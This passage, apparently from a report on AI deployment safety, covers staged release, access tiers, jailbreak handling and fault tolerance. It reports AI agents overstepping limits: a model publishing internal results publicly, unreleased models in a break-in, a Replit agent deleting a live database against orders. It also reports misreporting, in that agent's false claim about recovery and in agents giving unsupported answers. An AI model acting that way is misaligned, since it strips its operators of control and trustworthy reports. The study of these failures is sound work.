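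Research on a system's effects on people and society generally takes weeks, months or sometimes years, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. A developer that waited years at every step would hardly release anything, and people would go without a useful service in the meantime. The city can have specialists check a sample of answers every day and treat a wrong answer as a warning of later harm, instead of waiting for evictions. It can also keep a small random group of residents on the old website after the general release and compare the two groups six months later. That comparison helps only if the city is still willing to withdraw the chatbot.

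Competition makes long waits harder to maintain. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month, with GPT-6.1 Astra due in October (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). At that pace, an eight-week trial of one model would still be running when its successor was ready. OpenAI faced similar pressure in 2019. A senior employee told Shevlane that the spread of comparable models had contributed to the decision to release the full version of GPT-2.

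A common rule can remove much of this pressure, because a company loses less by waiting if its competitors have to wait too. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which the government can examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, as Associated Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports. But Holmberg describes the process as voluntary, and 30 days is too short to reveal harms that develop slowly. Companies can also cooperate without a law, as Hugging Face and AI21 did over GPT-2. That worked only until a group outside the arrangement released its own model, and many more groups could do so today.

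### When internal use does harm

Internal use is the safest stage for a chatbot that only produces text for its users to read, because the users are employees and nobody else has access. This is less true of an agent that can run programs and connect to the internet, since it may harm people who have nothing to do with the company. OpenAI's long-running model once published its results on a public website, although it was instructed to share them only inside the company. The consequences were minor, but other people had seen and used the results by the time OpenAI took them down. Unreleased models were also responsible for a break-in at Hugging Face, which by then hosted AI models for other developers, according to Mills.

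Anthropic made the objection in its reply to her: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It said its responsibility began in training and included how it used models itself. Jain likewise said OpenAI wanted its models to be safe both inside the company and when it shipped them to users.

Developers can treat internal use as a deployment with its own entry criterion. Before staff use an agent for real work, the developer can test it on isolated computers, then give it access to a few systems at a time and record what it does. The city could do the same on a smaller scale by letting its staff try the chatbot with invented residents before connecting it to real benefit records. These precautions will slow the work down, which is a particular drawback for a company that uses its strongest model to build the next one. But that company also has more reason to be careful, because an unnoticed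 fault in the model could affect everything that staff build with it.

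## Giving different users different access

Access tiers limit who may use a particular capability, and some tiers may never open to everyone. They differ from staged release, which controls when people get a system and normally ends with everyone having the same one. The city's chatbot could have three tiers: anyone can ask about the rules, a resident who logs in can also ask about her own claim, and a benefits officer can change claims. In the earlier misuse case, a man gave the chatbot his former partner's details to find out about her housing support. With tiers, ordinary software would open only the records linked to his own login, so the chatbot would not have to judge whether he was telling the truth.

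To run these tiers, the city has to check who people are or what they want the system for. Identity is easier to check because a resident can show a passport. No document proves a person's purpose, so organisations rely on indirect evidence such as an applicant's employer, qualifications and past work.

The software then uses the result to set each user's permissions and limits. An officer might be able to open only 40 claims a day. If a thief steals her password and the city notices after three days, he will have seen at most 120 claims. Without the limit, he could have copied every claim she had permission to open.

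The system also logs who opened which record, so the city can trace a leak to an account and revoke its access. Revocation can miss keys, the long passwords that programs often use to connect, and a missed key may keep working until somebody cancels it. If every key expires after a week, a stolen one stops working even if nobody notices the theft.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not release to the public. It was a general-purpose model, but unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of those flaws. Anthropic's researchers had asked an older model, Opus 4.6, to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in the same experiment.

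Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company restricted access to its model because criminals and hostile states could use it to attack important software, and because other developers would soon have similar models, so defenders needed a head start. The company named 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and offered up to $100 million in free usage.

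A company has an interest in describing its product as dangerously powerful. Willison (2026), an independent developer, acknowledged this in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* but thought the caution was justified. He looked up one of the flaws in the OpenBSD operating system and confirmed that the code around it was 27 years old. He also quoted maintainers of Linux and of curl, a widely used file-transfer tool, who said that AI-written bug reports had recently gone from mostly worthless to often very good. This is good evidence that AI models in general had become capable of finding software flaws, but weaker evidence that Mythos Preview was far ahead of models that anyone could already use.

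By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It said checking, reporting and fixing flaws now took longer than finding them.

### One model in two forms

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two forms: Fable 5 for the public, and Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, for the Glasswing partners. In Fable 5, classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. A weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers flagged requests, and the system notifies the user. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It had set the biology and chemistry classifiers so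 broadly that they caught most requests on those subjects.

When a harmless request is flagged by mistake, rerouting it to a weaker model gives the user a somewhat worse answer instead of none. But rerouting works only if the weaker model cannot do the dangerous task. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability for the high-risk requests.

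Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on both models for 30 days, even for business customers, because some attacks are visible only across many requests. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. Only a week before the launch, Anthropic had written that, as far as it knew, no developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release. The public had little means of checking its revised assessment.

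### The US order

Three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from both models. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. A developer can only enforce a tier based on something it has checked, and although Anthropic had vetted organisations for Mythos 5, it had never had reason to check the citizenship of everyone who used Fable 5.

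The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, and accounts of that report differ. RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence company, wrote that the researchers had reportedly described a jailbreak that gave access to Mythos 5, and that the White House was worried about China using the model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the technique only got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also write the demonstration code.

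The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of export controls of this kind, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called it unprecedented. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the government's concern. It argued that if every developer had to withdraw a model over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all releases of advanced models would stop.

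Many security experts agreed that the order was unjustified. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, told reporters that almost no one working in cybersecurity thought the order had "any factual basis", according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Stamos works for an AI security company, and his claim about the whole industry is hard to verify. But Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is specific, and Amazon or the government could have rerun it. The government could still reasonably worry that, with more effort, a technique that worked on simple flaws might work on serious ones.

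On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). So for several days, some organisations could use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, while nobody could use the safer Fable 5.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. The company began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposed scale is based on how much a jailbreak adds to what someone can do with existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily an attacker can use it, and how easily others can discover it. If Anthropic's tests are right,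 Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion.

### Access to the 5.2 models

In October 2026, Anthropic expanded an application scheme for security professionals and moved the Glasswing members into it. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
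| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks that test an organisation's defences | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks that test critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations give their registration details. Applicants for Red Team Access must also provide evidence of their purpose. A company's own testers can offer professional certificates or an edited report of past work, and must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand. The US government helps review applications for Specialized Access.

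If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its maximum number of users, all of its workspaces lose access until it removes some users. Defense Access keys expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 the tier will not allow keys at all. Anthropic keeps users' data by default, although some customers are exempt, and it can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies. Every tier forbids extortion and attacks that take services offline.

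Anthropic kept the two forms when it updated the model on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In most Claude applications, Fable 5.2 sends flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to the newer Opus 5 (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2*). Security teams and life scientists can apply through separate programmes for Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, *Claude Mythos 5.2*). In April, about 50 organisations chosen by Anthropic had access to a model of this class. By November, independent researchers with a passport could apply for its successor and expect an answer in two days.

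### Gemini 4 Argon

Google took a similar approach in September when it announced the Fairwind Program, which gives governments and trusted partners limited access to Google's most advanced cyber defence tools (Flynn, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, 2026). Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* lists healthcare providers and telecommunications services among the defenders given priority. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google launches two Gemini 3.8 models with cutting-edge reasoning capabilities* (2026), members could use Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, while the public got Gemini 3.8 Flash, which was built on the same technical foundation.

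On 30 September, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, but withheld it from the public (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Trusted cyber defenders got access first, and paying developers and subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan were to follow (Kanchwala, *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*, 2026). Access would widen once Google was convinced the model was robust enough (Schenck, *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026).

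Google restricted access to Argon for 13 days, then opened it to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). It was also available in Google Search's AI Mode (Moon, 2026, *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*). The restriction on Argon was therefore a short staged release, whereas Flash Cyber is a true access tier. Thirteen days is long enough for a defender to use a new model to find flaws, but often too short to fix them and get customers to install the fixes.

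### Age as an access tier

A consumer product cannot ask millions of people for professional references, but it may need to treat children differently from adults. A service that asks only for a date of birth will get false answers from children who want the adult version. If it requires identity documents from everyone, it will collect a lot of sensitive data and exclude adults without them.

OpenAI estimates the ages of ChatGPT users from their behaviour and account details. It announced the plan in September 2025, a few weeks after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company, and began using the system in January 2026. The system considers the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, what times of day the person is active and how they use the service over time. If it estimates that the user is under 18, or if OpenAI is not confident either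 way, ChatGPT applies its teenage settings. These reduce exposure to graphic violence, sexual or violent role play, depictions of self-harm, dangerous online challenges and content that promotes extreme dieting. Adults misjudged by the system can restore full access by sending a selfie or identity document to Persona, an identity-checking company.

The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that the system had at one point classed about 12% of minors as adults. OpenAI was then planning an "adult mode" that would allow sexual conversations, and had already postponed it. That figure is for an early version, and the current system may be more accurate. How often it mistakes adults for minors is less well documented.

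Suppose a service has a million users, a tenth of them minors. It fails to identify 12% of the minors and wrongly restricts an assumed 5% of the adults.

| | Teenage settings | Adult settings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 88,000 | 12,000 | 100,000 |
| Adults | 45,000 | 855,000 | 900,000 |

A third of the people with teenage settings would be adults, and 12,000 children would have the adult version. The developer can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. If a user is a minor with probability *p*, and giving a child the adult version is nine times as bad as restricting an adult, then the expected harm is 9*p* for the adult version and 1 − *p* for the teenage one. The teenage version is therefore better when *p* is above 0.1.

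The ratio of nine is a value judgement, and it should vary with the capability. If the system treats a child as an adult, the child may get sexual role play or a conversation about self-harm without the extra protections, which could contribute to the death of a child in crisis. An adult treated as a child usually just loses access to some content until they prove their age, so a low threshold makes sense for the most dangerous material. A low threshold would be hard to justify for frank medical information about sex, which adults and many teenagers need.

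Age checks have their own risks. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users from a supplier that handled customer support, including appeals about age. Estimating age from a selfie reveals less than an ID does but is less accurate. In a 2024 evaluation by NIST, the US standards agency, even the best software was wrong by about three years on average, so it could easily mistake a 16-year-old for an adult. A child can also avoid the check by using a parent's account.

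### Leaks and impostors

Checks on users fail when a trusted person passes on access or an outsider pretends to be someone else. In April 2026, Anthropic investigated a report that a small group from a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview without permission through an Anthropic supplier's systems. Impersonation is easier on public services. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract its models' abilities.

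Vetting can still remove most attackers. If 10,000 people apply for an unrestricted model and 100 of them are criminals, a developer that rejects 95% of the criminals and 10% of the genuine applicants admits five criminals and 8,910 genuine users. The share of criminals falls from one in 100 to about one in 1,800. But five criminals with an unrestricted model could do more harm than 100 with a restricted one, so the developer also needs to limit, log and revoke access. A spy who works for a genuine security company would pass most identity checks, and the developer might be able to detect the spy only through the logs.

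### Legitimate users who lose access

In the same example, the developer turns away 990 genuine applicants, about ten for every criminal it stops. They may include the people whose work would benefit most, such as a volunteer who maintains an important program but has no certificates. Anthropic's scheme accommodates some of them by letting individuals apply for Defense Access. Rejected applicants can try again after seven days, and they can also use the public model. But rerouting mainly affects security and biology, so people who work in these fields are the most likely to get a weaker answer.

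Anthropic acknowledges that even approved users may have requests refused, and that reviews for Red Team Access are taking longer than two weeks because of high demand. A developer could estimate how many legitimate users it is shutting out by having experts review a random sample of rejected applications and rerouted requests. The published figure of fewer than 5% of sessions cannot provide that estimate, because it combines all users and does not separate false alarms from correct ones.

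### The power of the gatekeeper

Selective access also gives AI companies power over other businesses. *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (Axios, 2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security company with the model might offer services that its competitors could not match. Axios also points out that tiered access lets the developer sell its most powerful product while presenting itself as careful.

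The numbers make this a serious concern. In June Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. About 200 organisations had Mythos Preview, which is roughly one in a thousand even if the estimate is read as only 200,000. Some of those with access, including Google and Amazon, were Anthropic's competitors or business partners.

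Published criteria make favouritism harder, and Anthropic's October scheme clearly improves on a private list. But Anthropic still decides who meets the criteria and can withdraw access at its discretion. When it launched Glasswing, the company suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such work. Governments can also control access, but the June order shows that they are not necessarily more open about their reasons. After officials began approving customers for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as well, Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, objected that they were choosing "company by company" without a law or a process. An outside body with published rules and a right of appeal would address much of her complaint, though it would need enough staff to decide quickly.

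### When similar models become available

Restricting access to one company's model achieves little once people can download an equally capable one, because the developer of a downloaded model can't check who uses it or revoke their access. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. On that estimate, restricting Mythos Preview would only delay wider access to its capabilities.

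Kimi K2.7 reproduced the Amazon findings, but the flaws were simple and many models could find them, so the result does not show that this time had already run out. It shows that a developer gains little by restricting abilities that are already widespread. Anthropic deliberately set its classifiers to block some routine defensive work as a safety margin, which inconveniences defenders while attackers can use another model.

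The value of a delay depends on what defenders do with it. If partners find 10,000 flaws but fix only a tenth of them before a similar model becomes public, attackers can look for the other 9,000.

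## Building systems that tolerate faults

Even in a well-tested system with carefully chosen users, some part will eventually fail during use. Fault tolerance is the ability to keep service acceptable after such a failure, or to stop safely. Engineers traditionally design the system to detect an error, contain it, and then recover.

Suppose the benefits office uploads a new table of rules in which someone has typed the monthly income limit for housing support as 180 instead of 1,800. The city's chatbot would wrongly tell almost everyone who asked that they were ineligible. A simple check could detect the error by flagging any limit that has changed by more than a fifth since the last table. The software would then contain the error by rejecting the new table, and recover by going back to the old one and alerting the web team.

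*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) lists classic recovery techniques, including returning to a saved state and using a recovery block, in which a program tests its own result and tries a different method if the result fails.

Both techniques depend on detecting the fault. If someone had typed 1,700 instead of 1,800, the check would have let the table through, and residents with incomes between the two figures would have got wrong advice until somebody complained. Wrong advice from a language model is often just as hard to detect.

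### Copies that vote

Hardware engineers often install three copies of a component and use whatever output at least two of them agree on. If each copy fails independently with probability *p*, the majority is wrong with probability

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³.

When *p* is 1%, this comes to about 0.03%, so three copies fail about a thirtieth as often as one.

Duplicate hardware protects against a loose wire or a worn part, but identical copies of a program contain identical bugs. In the 1970s, software engineers proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write their own programs to the same specification and the system uses the majority output. With only two programs, the system can detect a disagreement but cannot determine which output is correct.

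Running two programs for the same job is still useful if the system can do something safe when they disagree. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) gives two examples. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing flaps and slats. If their outputs stayed too far apart, the system disconnected, which was safe because the crew could fly and land without it. On the railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement turned the signals red.

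Voting is harder when the output is language, because two correct answers may share few words, and two nearly identical answers may have opposite meanings if only one contains "not". The city could avoid this problem by having three models each pick one of its 120 checked answers by number, so that the software only has to compare the numbers.

### A simple controller in reserve

In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller normally runs the system, and a much simpler one that engineers have verified serves as a backup. A monitor switches to the simple controller before the system reaches a state from which that controller could not recover. Lui Sha, who helped develop the idea, gave the Boeing 777 as an example in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). The plane's main flight controls were new, but it also had a secondary controller based on those of the older 747.

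Suppose a delivery vehicle is travelling at 10 metres a second and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres a second every second. It needs *v*²/2*a*, or 10 metres, to stop. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, it travels another 2 metres, and if the monitor checks ten times a second, it can travel 1 metre more between checks. The monitor should therefore switch to the braking controller whenever an obstacle is within 13 metres. This rule keeps the vehicle from hitting a stationary obstacle whatever the complex controller does, so engineers do not have to verify that controller, which might be a neural network.

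The guarantee depends on its assumptions. On ice, the brakes might slow the vehicle by only 1 metre per second every second, so it would need 50 metres to stop. If both controllers use the same camera and it misses a pedestrian, neither will brake.

Simplex also needs a simple controller that is known to be safe and a boundary that a monitor can calculate. These exist for braking but not for conversation. The city could use prepared answers as its simple controller, but the monitor would have to detect when the main model's answer was false, which can be as hard as answering the question correctly.

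### Handing over to a weaker model or a person

A fallback takes over when the main component fails or produces a low-confidence result. The fallback can be a weaker model, as it is when Anthropic reroutes flagged requests from Fable 5. The city could also switch to a smaller model whenever its main one was overloaded. Because the smaller model would make more mistakes, it should have a narrower job, such as telling residents which documents to bring. It would also need the same safeguards as the main model. Otherwise an attacker could overload the main model to reach the less protected one.

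People make better fallbacks in some respects because they can draw on knowledge that no model has, but there are rarely enough of them for an emergency. Suppose a city's chatbot gets 5,000 questions a day and passes 200 of them to staff, who can handle 250. If the model fails for a day, all 5,000 questions go to staff, and 4,750 are left unanswered. Once the model is working again, staff have time for only 50 extra questions a day, so they would need 95 days to clear the backlog. The city should decide beforehand which residents to help first, such as those with a deadline that week.

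A person who takes over may also trust the system too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) warns of this "automation bias" and adds that some systems make decisions too quickly for anyone to supervise.

### Irreversible actions, cut-offs and reduced service

Other patterns limit the damage an undetected error can do. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database belonging to the software investor Jason Lemkin, although he had told it to change nothing. It then wrongly told him that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive said the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones, so that an agent's mistakes during development could not affect real data.

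The city could make many of its chatbot's actions reversible in a similar way. When an agent closes a claim, the software could hide the record for 30 days before deleting it. It could also hold any change of bank account for a day and text the resident at her old number. The delay would inconvenience people who really had changed banks, and it would not help with actions that take effect at once and can't be undone, such as giving a violent man his former partner's new address.

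In software, a circuit breaker automatically stops the system from using a component that has failed too often. Suppose 2% of the chatbot's searches in the claims database normally fail, and the software cuts the database off if eight or more in a batch of 100 fail. A healthy database would trigger the circuit breaker by chance in about one batch in 1,100, or once every three weeks at 5,000 searches a day. If the failure rate jumped to 20%, the first full batch would almost certainly trigger it.

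The cut-off only counts failures that the software can detect. If the database quickly returns a well-formatted record that belongs to somebody else, the software counts it as a success. An attacker could also trigger the cut-off by sending searches that fail, which would block everyone else from using the database.

With the database cut off, the chatbot could still explain the general rules without discussing individual claims. It would have to make the change obvious. Otherwise, a resident who asks "Will I be paid on Friday?" and reads that payments usually go out on Fridays may think the chatbot has checked her claim.

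### The arithmetic of layers

Developers usually combine several safeguards and hope that one will catch what another misses. If three safeguards each miss 10% of harmful requests, and their misses are independent, all three will miss the same request 0.1% of the time (0.1³).

Now suppose that a fifth of each safeguard's misses are common to all three, perhaps because the requests are in a language that none of the training data covered. These shared misses make up 2% of all harmful requests. Each safeguard misses another 8% separately, so the joint rate is

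0.02 + 0.08³ ≈ 0.0205.

The safeguards fail together about 2% of the time, some twenty times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Reliability engineers call this common-cause failure, because the safeguards fail for the same reason. The rate depends heavily on how many of the misses are shared.

| Share of each safeguard's misses common to all three | Harmful requests that get through, out of 10,000 |
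|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| A twentieth | 59 |
| A fifth | 205 |
| Half | 501 |
| All | 1,000 |

Adding a fourth safeguard with the same shared weakness would stop only about five more of the 205 requests in the middle row. Replacing one of the three with a safeguard that also misses 10%, but independently of the other two, would cut the number of missed requests from 205 to 26. Developers should therefore choose a new safeguard partly for how its misses differ from those of the existing ones.

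*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) gives the example of a 1961 accident in which one event defeated several safeguards. An American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped a nuclear bomb that had four safety mechanisms. The break-up made two of them ineffective, and the fall disengaged another. An engineer who multiplied the mechanisms' small probabilities of failure would have badly underestimated the risk, because a single accident disabled three of them.

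### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Nancy Leveson, who later developed STPA, and John Knight tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decided from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Every program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

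Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, and eight failed together on two of those inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that there would have been only about 127 joint failures if the programs had failed independently.

Some of the shared mistakes were in geometry. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, which must be either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. The program by the student with the most experience of this kind of software also shared several faults with others, which weakens the objection critics could raise that students make more mistakes than professionals. Knight and Leveson concluded that voting may improve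 reliability less than a calculation assuming independent failures predicts, not that it is useless.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to AI coding agents built on 23 models and had them write programs in three languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the initial tests. Across a million inputs, two or more of these 48 failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 times expected if failures were independent.

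Changing the programming language hardly helped. Shape of Code found 426 joint failures among the Pascal programs and 424 each among the Python and Rust programs. At least 416 of the 429 inputs must therefore have caused two or more programs to fail in all three languages.

Voting still cut failures by two-thirds, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three. About two-thirds of the possible groups never failed at all. But if the programs had failed independently, voting would have removed more than 99.9% of the failures. Spreading the 115 joint failures expected under independence over the 1,128 possible pairs of programs, with three pairs in each group, gives an average of only about 0.3 failures per group.

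Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to ambiguous or especially hard parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson had not thought their specification was to blame. If it was, a clearer specification would help more than extra programs.

The launch program is only one problem, but Nogueira and colleagues got a similar result on 224 programming problems with twelve models. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. That share was below 30% when all the programs came from the same model. Using different models helped much more than changing the language or the prompt.

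### Models that make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models from competing companies make different mistakes, as a developer might expect. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and those of 349 models to another 12,032. For pairs of models, they recorded how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

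| | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 71 models | 60% | 33% |
| 349 models | 42% | 13% |

When three models vote on an answer and two are wrong, the vote is undecided if the two choose different answers, which at least alerts the system to a problem. If they choose the same wrong answer, they outvote the model that is right.

Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. Some of this agreement must come from the questions, since one wrong answer is often more plausible than the others. Better models also make fewer mistakes, so a vote among them may still be more reliable than a vote among weaker ones. But developers can't count on better models to make their checks more independent.

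Kim and colleagues also had one model mark another's answers. The marker tended to overestimate models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. A safeguard model that resembles the model it checks has the same weakness. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) extends the argument to companies that use similar models to write, defend and test their software. The models that defend and test the software are likely to miss flaws introduced by the model that wrote it.

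The effect of correlated errors on a panel of models is measured in Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. If *k* models have an average correlation of *φ* between their errors, the panel is worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

independent votes. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes. However many similar models joined the panel, it could never be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

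All nine models answered 51 of the 1,000 questions incorrectly. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one question. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two other sets of questions, the best member was more accurate than the panel.

This experiment counted the answer chosen by most of 100 people as correct. People often disagreed, so some of the models' "errors" may have been reasonable readings, and the exact figure of 2.2 would probably not carry over to clear-cut questions. But differences in difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's poor result on the main set, and a test in which models chose the better of two answers also gave about two effective votes.

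### Agents whose tools break

Many AI agents depend on outside tools, such as databases and search services, which can fail even when the model works properly. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (October 2026) studied these failures in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

To make the faults realistic, the researchers used a language model to classify 57,240 discussions of software problems and changes from 1,774 public tool projects. They then put a program between the agent and its tools that could produce six kinds of fault: a slightly altered result, a wrong result, a result in the wrong format, an error message, a delay, or no reply at all. About 71% of the faults were error messages, and 19% were bad results without a warning. In 91% of cases the fault was permanent, so retrying would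 not help.

The researchers tested two of OpenAI's open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and the larger gpt-oss-120b, in three software frameworks for running agents. Each pairing of model and framework attempted 25 tasks three times under each of three conditions, for a total of 1,350 runs. A separate model scored the results out of ten.

With faults, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23. Most runs still finished (95.6% for the smaller model and 91.1% for the larger one), so a developer who counted only crashes and timeouts would have missed most of the damage. Part of the drop was unavoidable, since no agent can get live data from a service that never responds. Scores fell most on tasks that relied on live data or long chains of steps, and by only 19% on unit conversion.

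The larger model did not keep a greater share of its normal score than the smaller one when tools failed. This is limited evidence about the effect of size, because the two models scored about the same without faults and the margin of error was wide. Both models also date from 2025 and come from one family. The study shows that a larger model does not automatically perform better with broken tools, but a much more capable one still might.

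The choice of framework seemed to matter more. Agents in LangChain lost less than agents in the other two frameworks, perhaps because of how LangChain handles error messages. But they also encountered fewer faults than agents in one of those frameworks, and Iannillo and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

In 6% of the runs with faults, the agent gave a plausible answer with little or no support from its tools. One agent did all its unit conversions from memory and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task but 1.2 for its use of tools. Converting units from memory may be harmless, but an agent that made up the status of a resident's claim would hide a fault that could otherwise be detected. Agents gave unsupported answers almost as often in runs without faults, so ordinary software should check that the necessary search took place before showing the answer.

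### Why a team of agents can check less

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that adding agents to a task can reduce the checks on it. In one experiment, they asked AI agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and money.

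Either one agent did all the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight coders built on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for those written by one agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent Claude models, but only one and five points for two less capable ones. More capable models did not always have wider gaps. When the agents built a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points.

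Records of the sepsis runs suggest why the teams did worse. Their agents were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients, and try to fix it if they noticed. Each coder kept to its own part and none looked after the whole program, a pattern psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Across all the models, a single agent's program scored 24 points higher than a team's, but the difference shrank to four points when the researchers controlled for whether agents tested the program, found the problem and tried to fix it.

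That is good evidence for the explanation but not proof, because another model labelled the records and something else could have affected both the checking and the score. The same behaviour explained the gap in the news experiment less well.

The researchers tried several remedies. A group chat helped only some of the models, and having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were instructed to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety also failed to close the gap. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone and to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. This brought teams back to about the level of a single agent in the sepsis task, but it worked less well for one model in the news task.

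The safety lead helped mainly by restoring testing and repairs, while the specification seems to have made the coders more cautious. More caution also costs money, since a program can catch every case of sepsis by treating everybody, including people who don't have it. Anthropic made all the models and supported the research, so developers using other models should test the remedy before relying on it.

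### When stopping is dangerous

Most of these patterns assume that the system can do something safe once it detects a fault. A lift can stop and a railway signal can turn red, but some systems have no state that is always safe.

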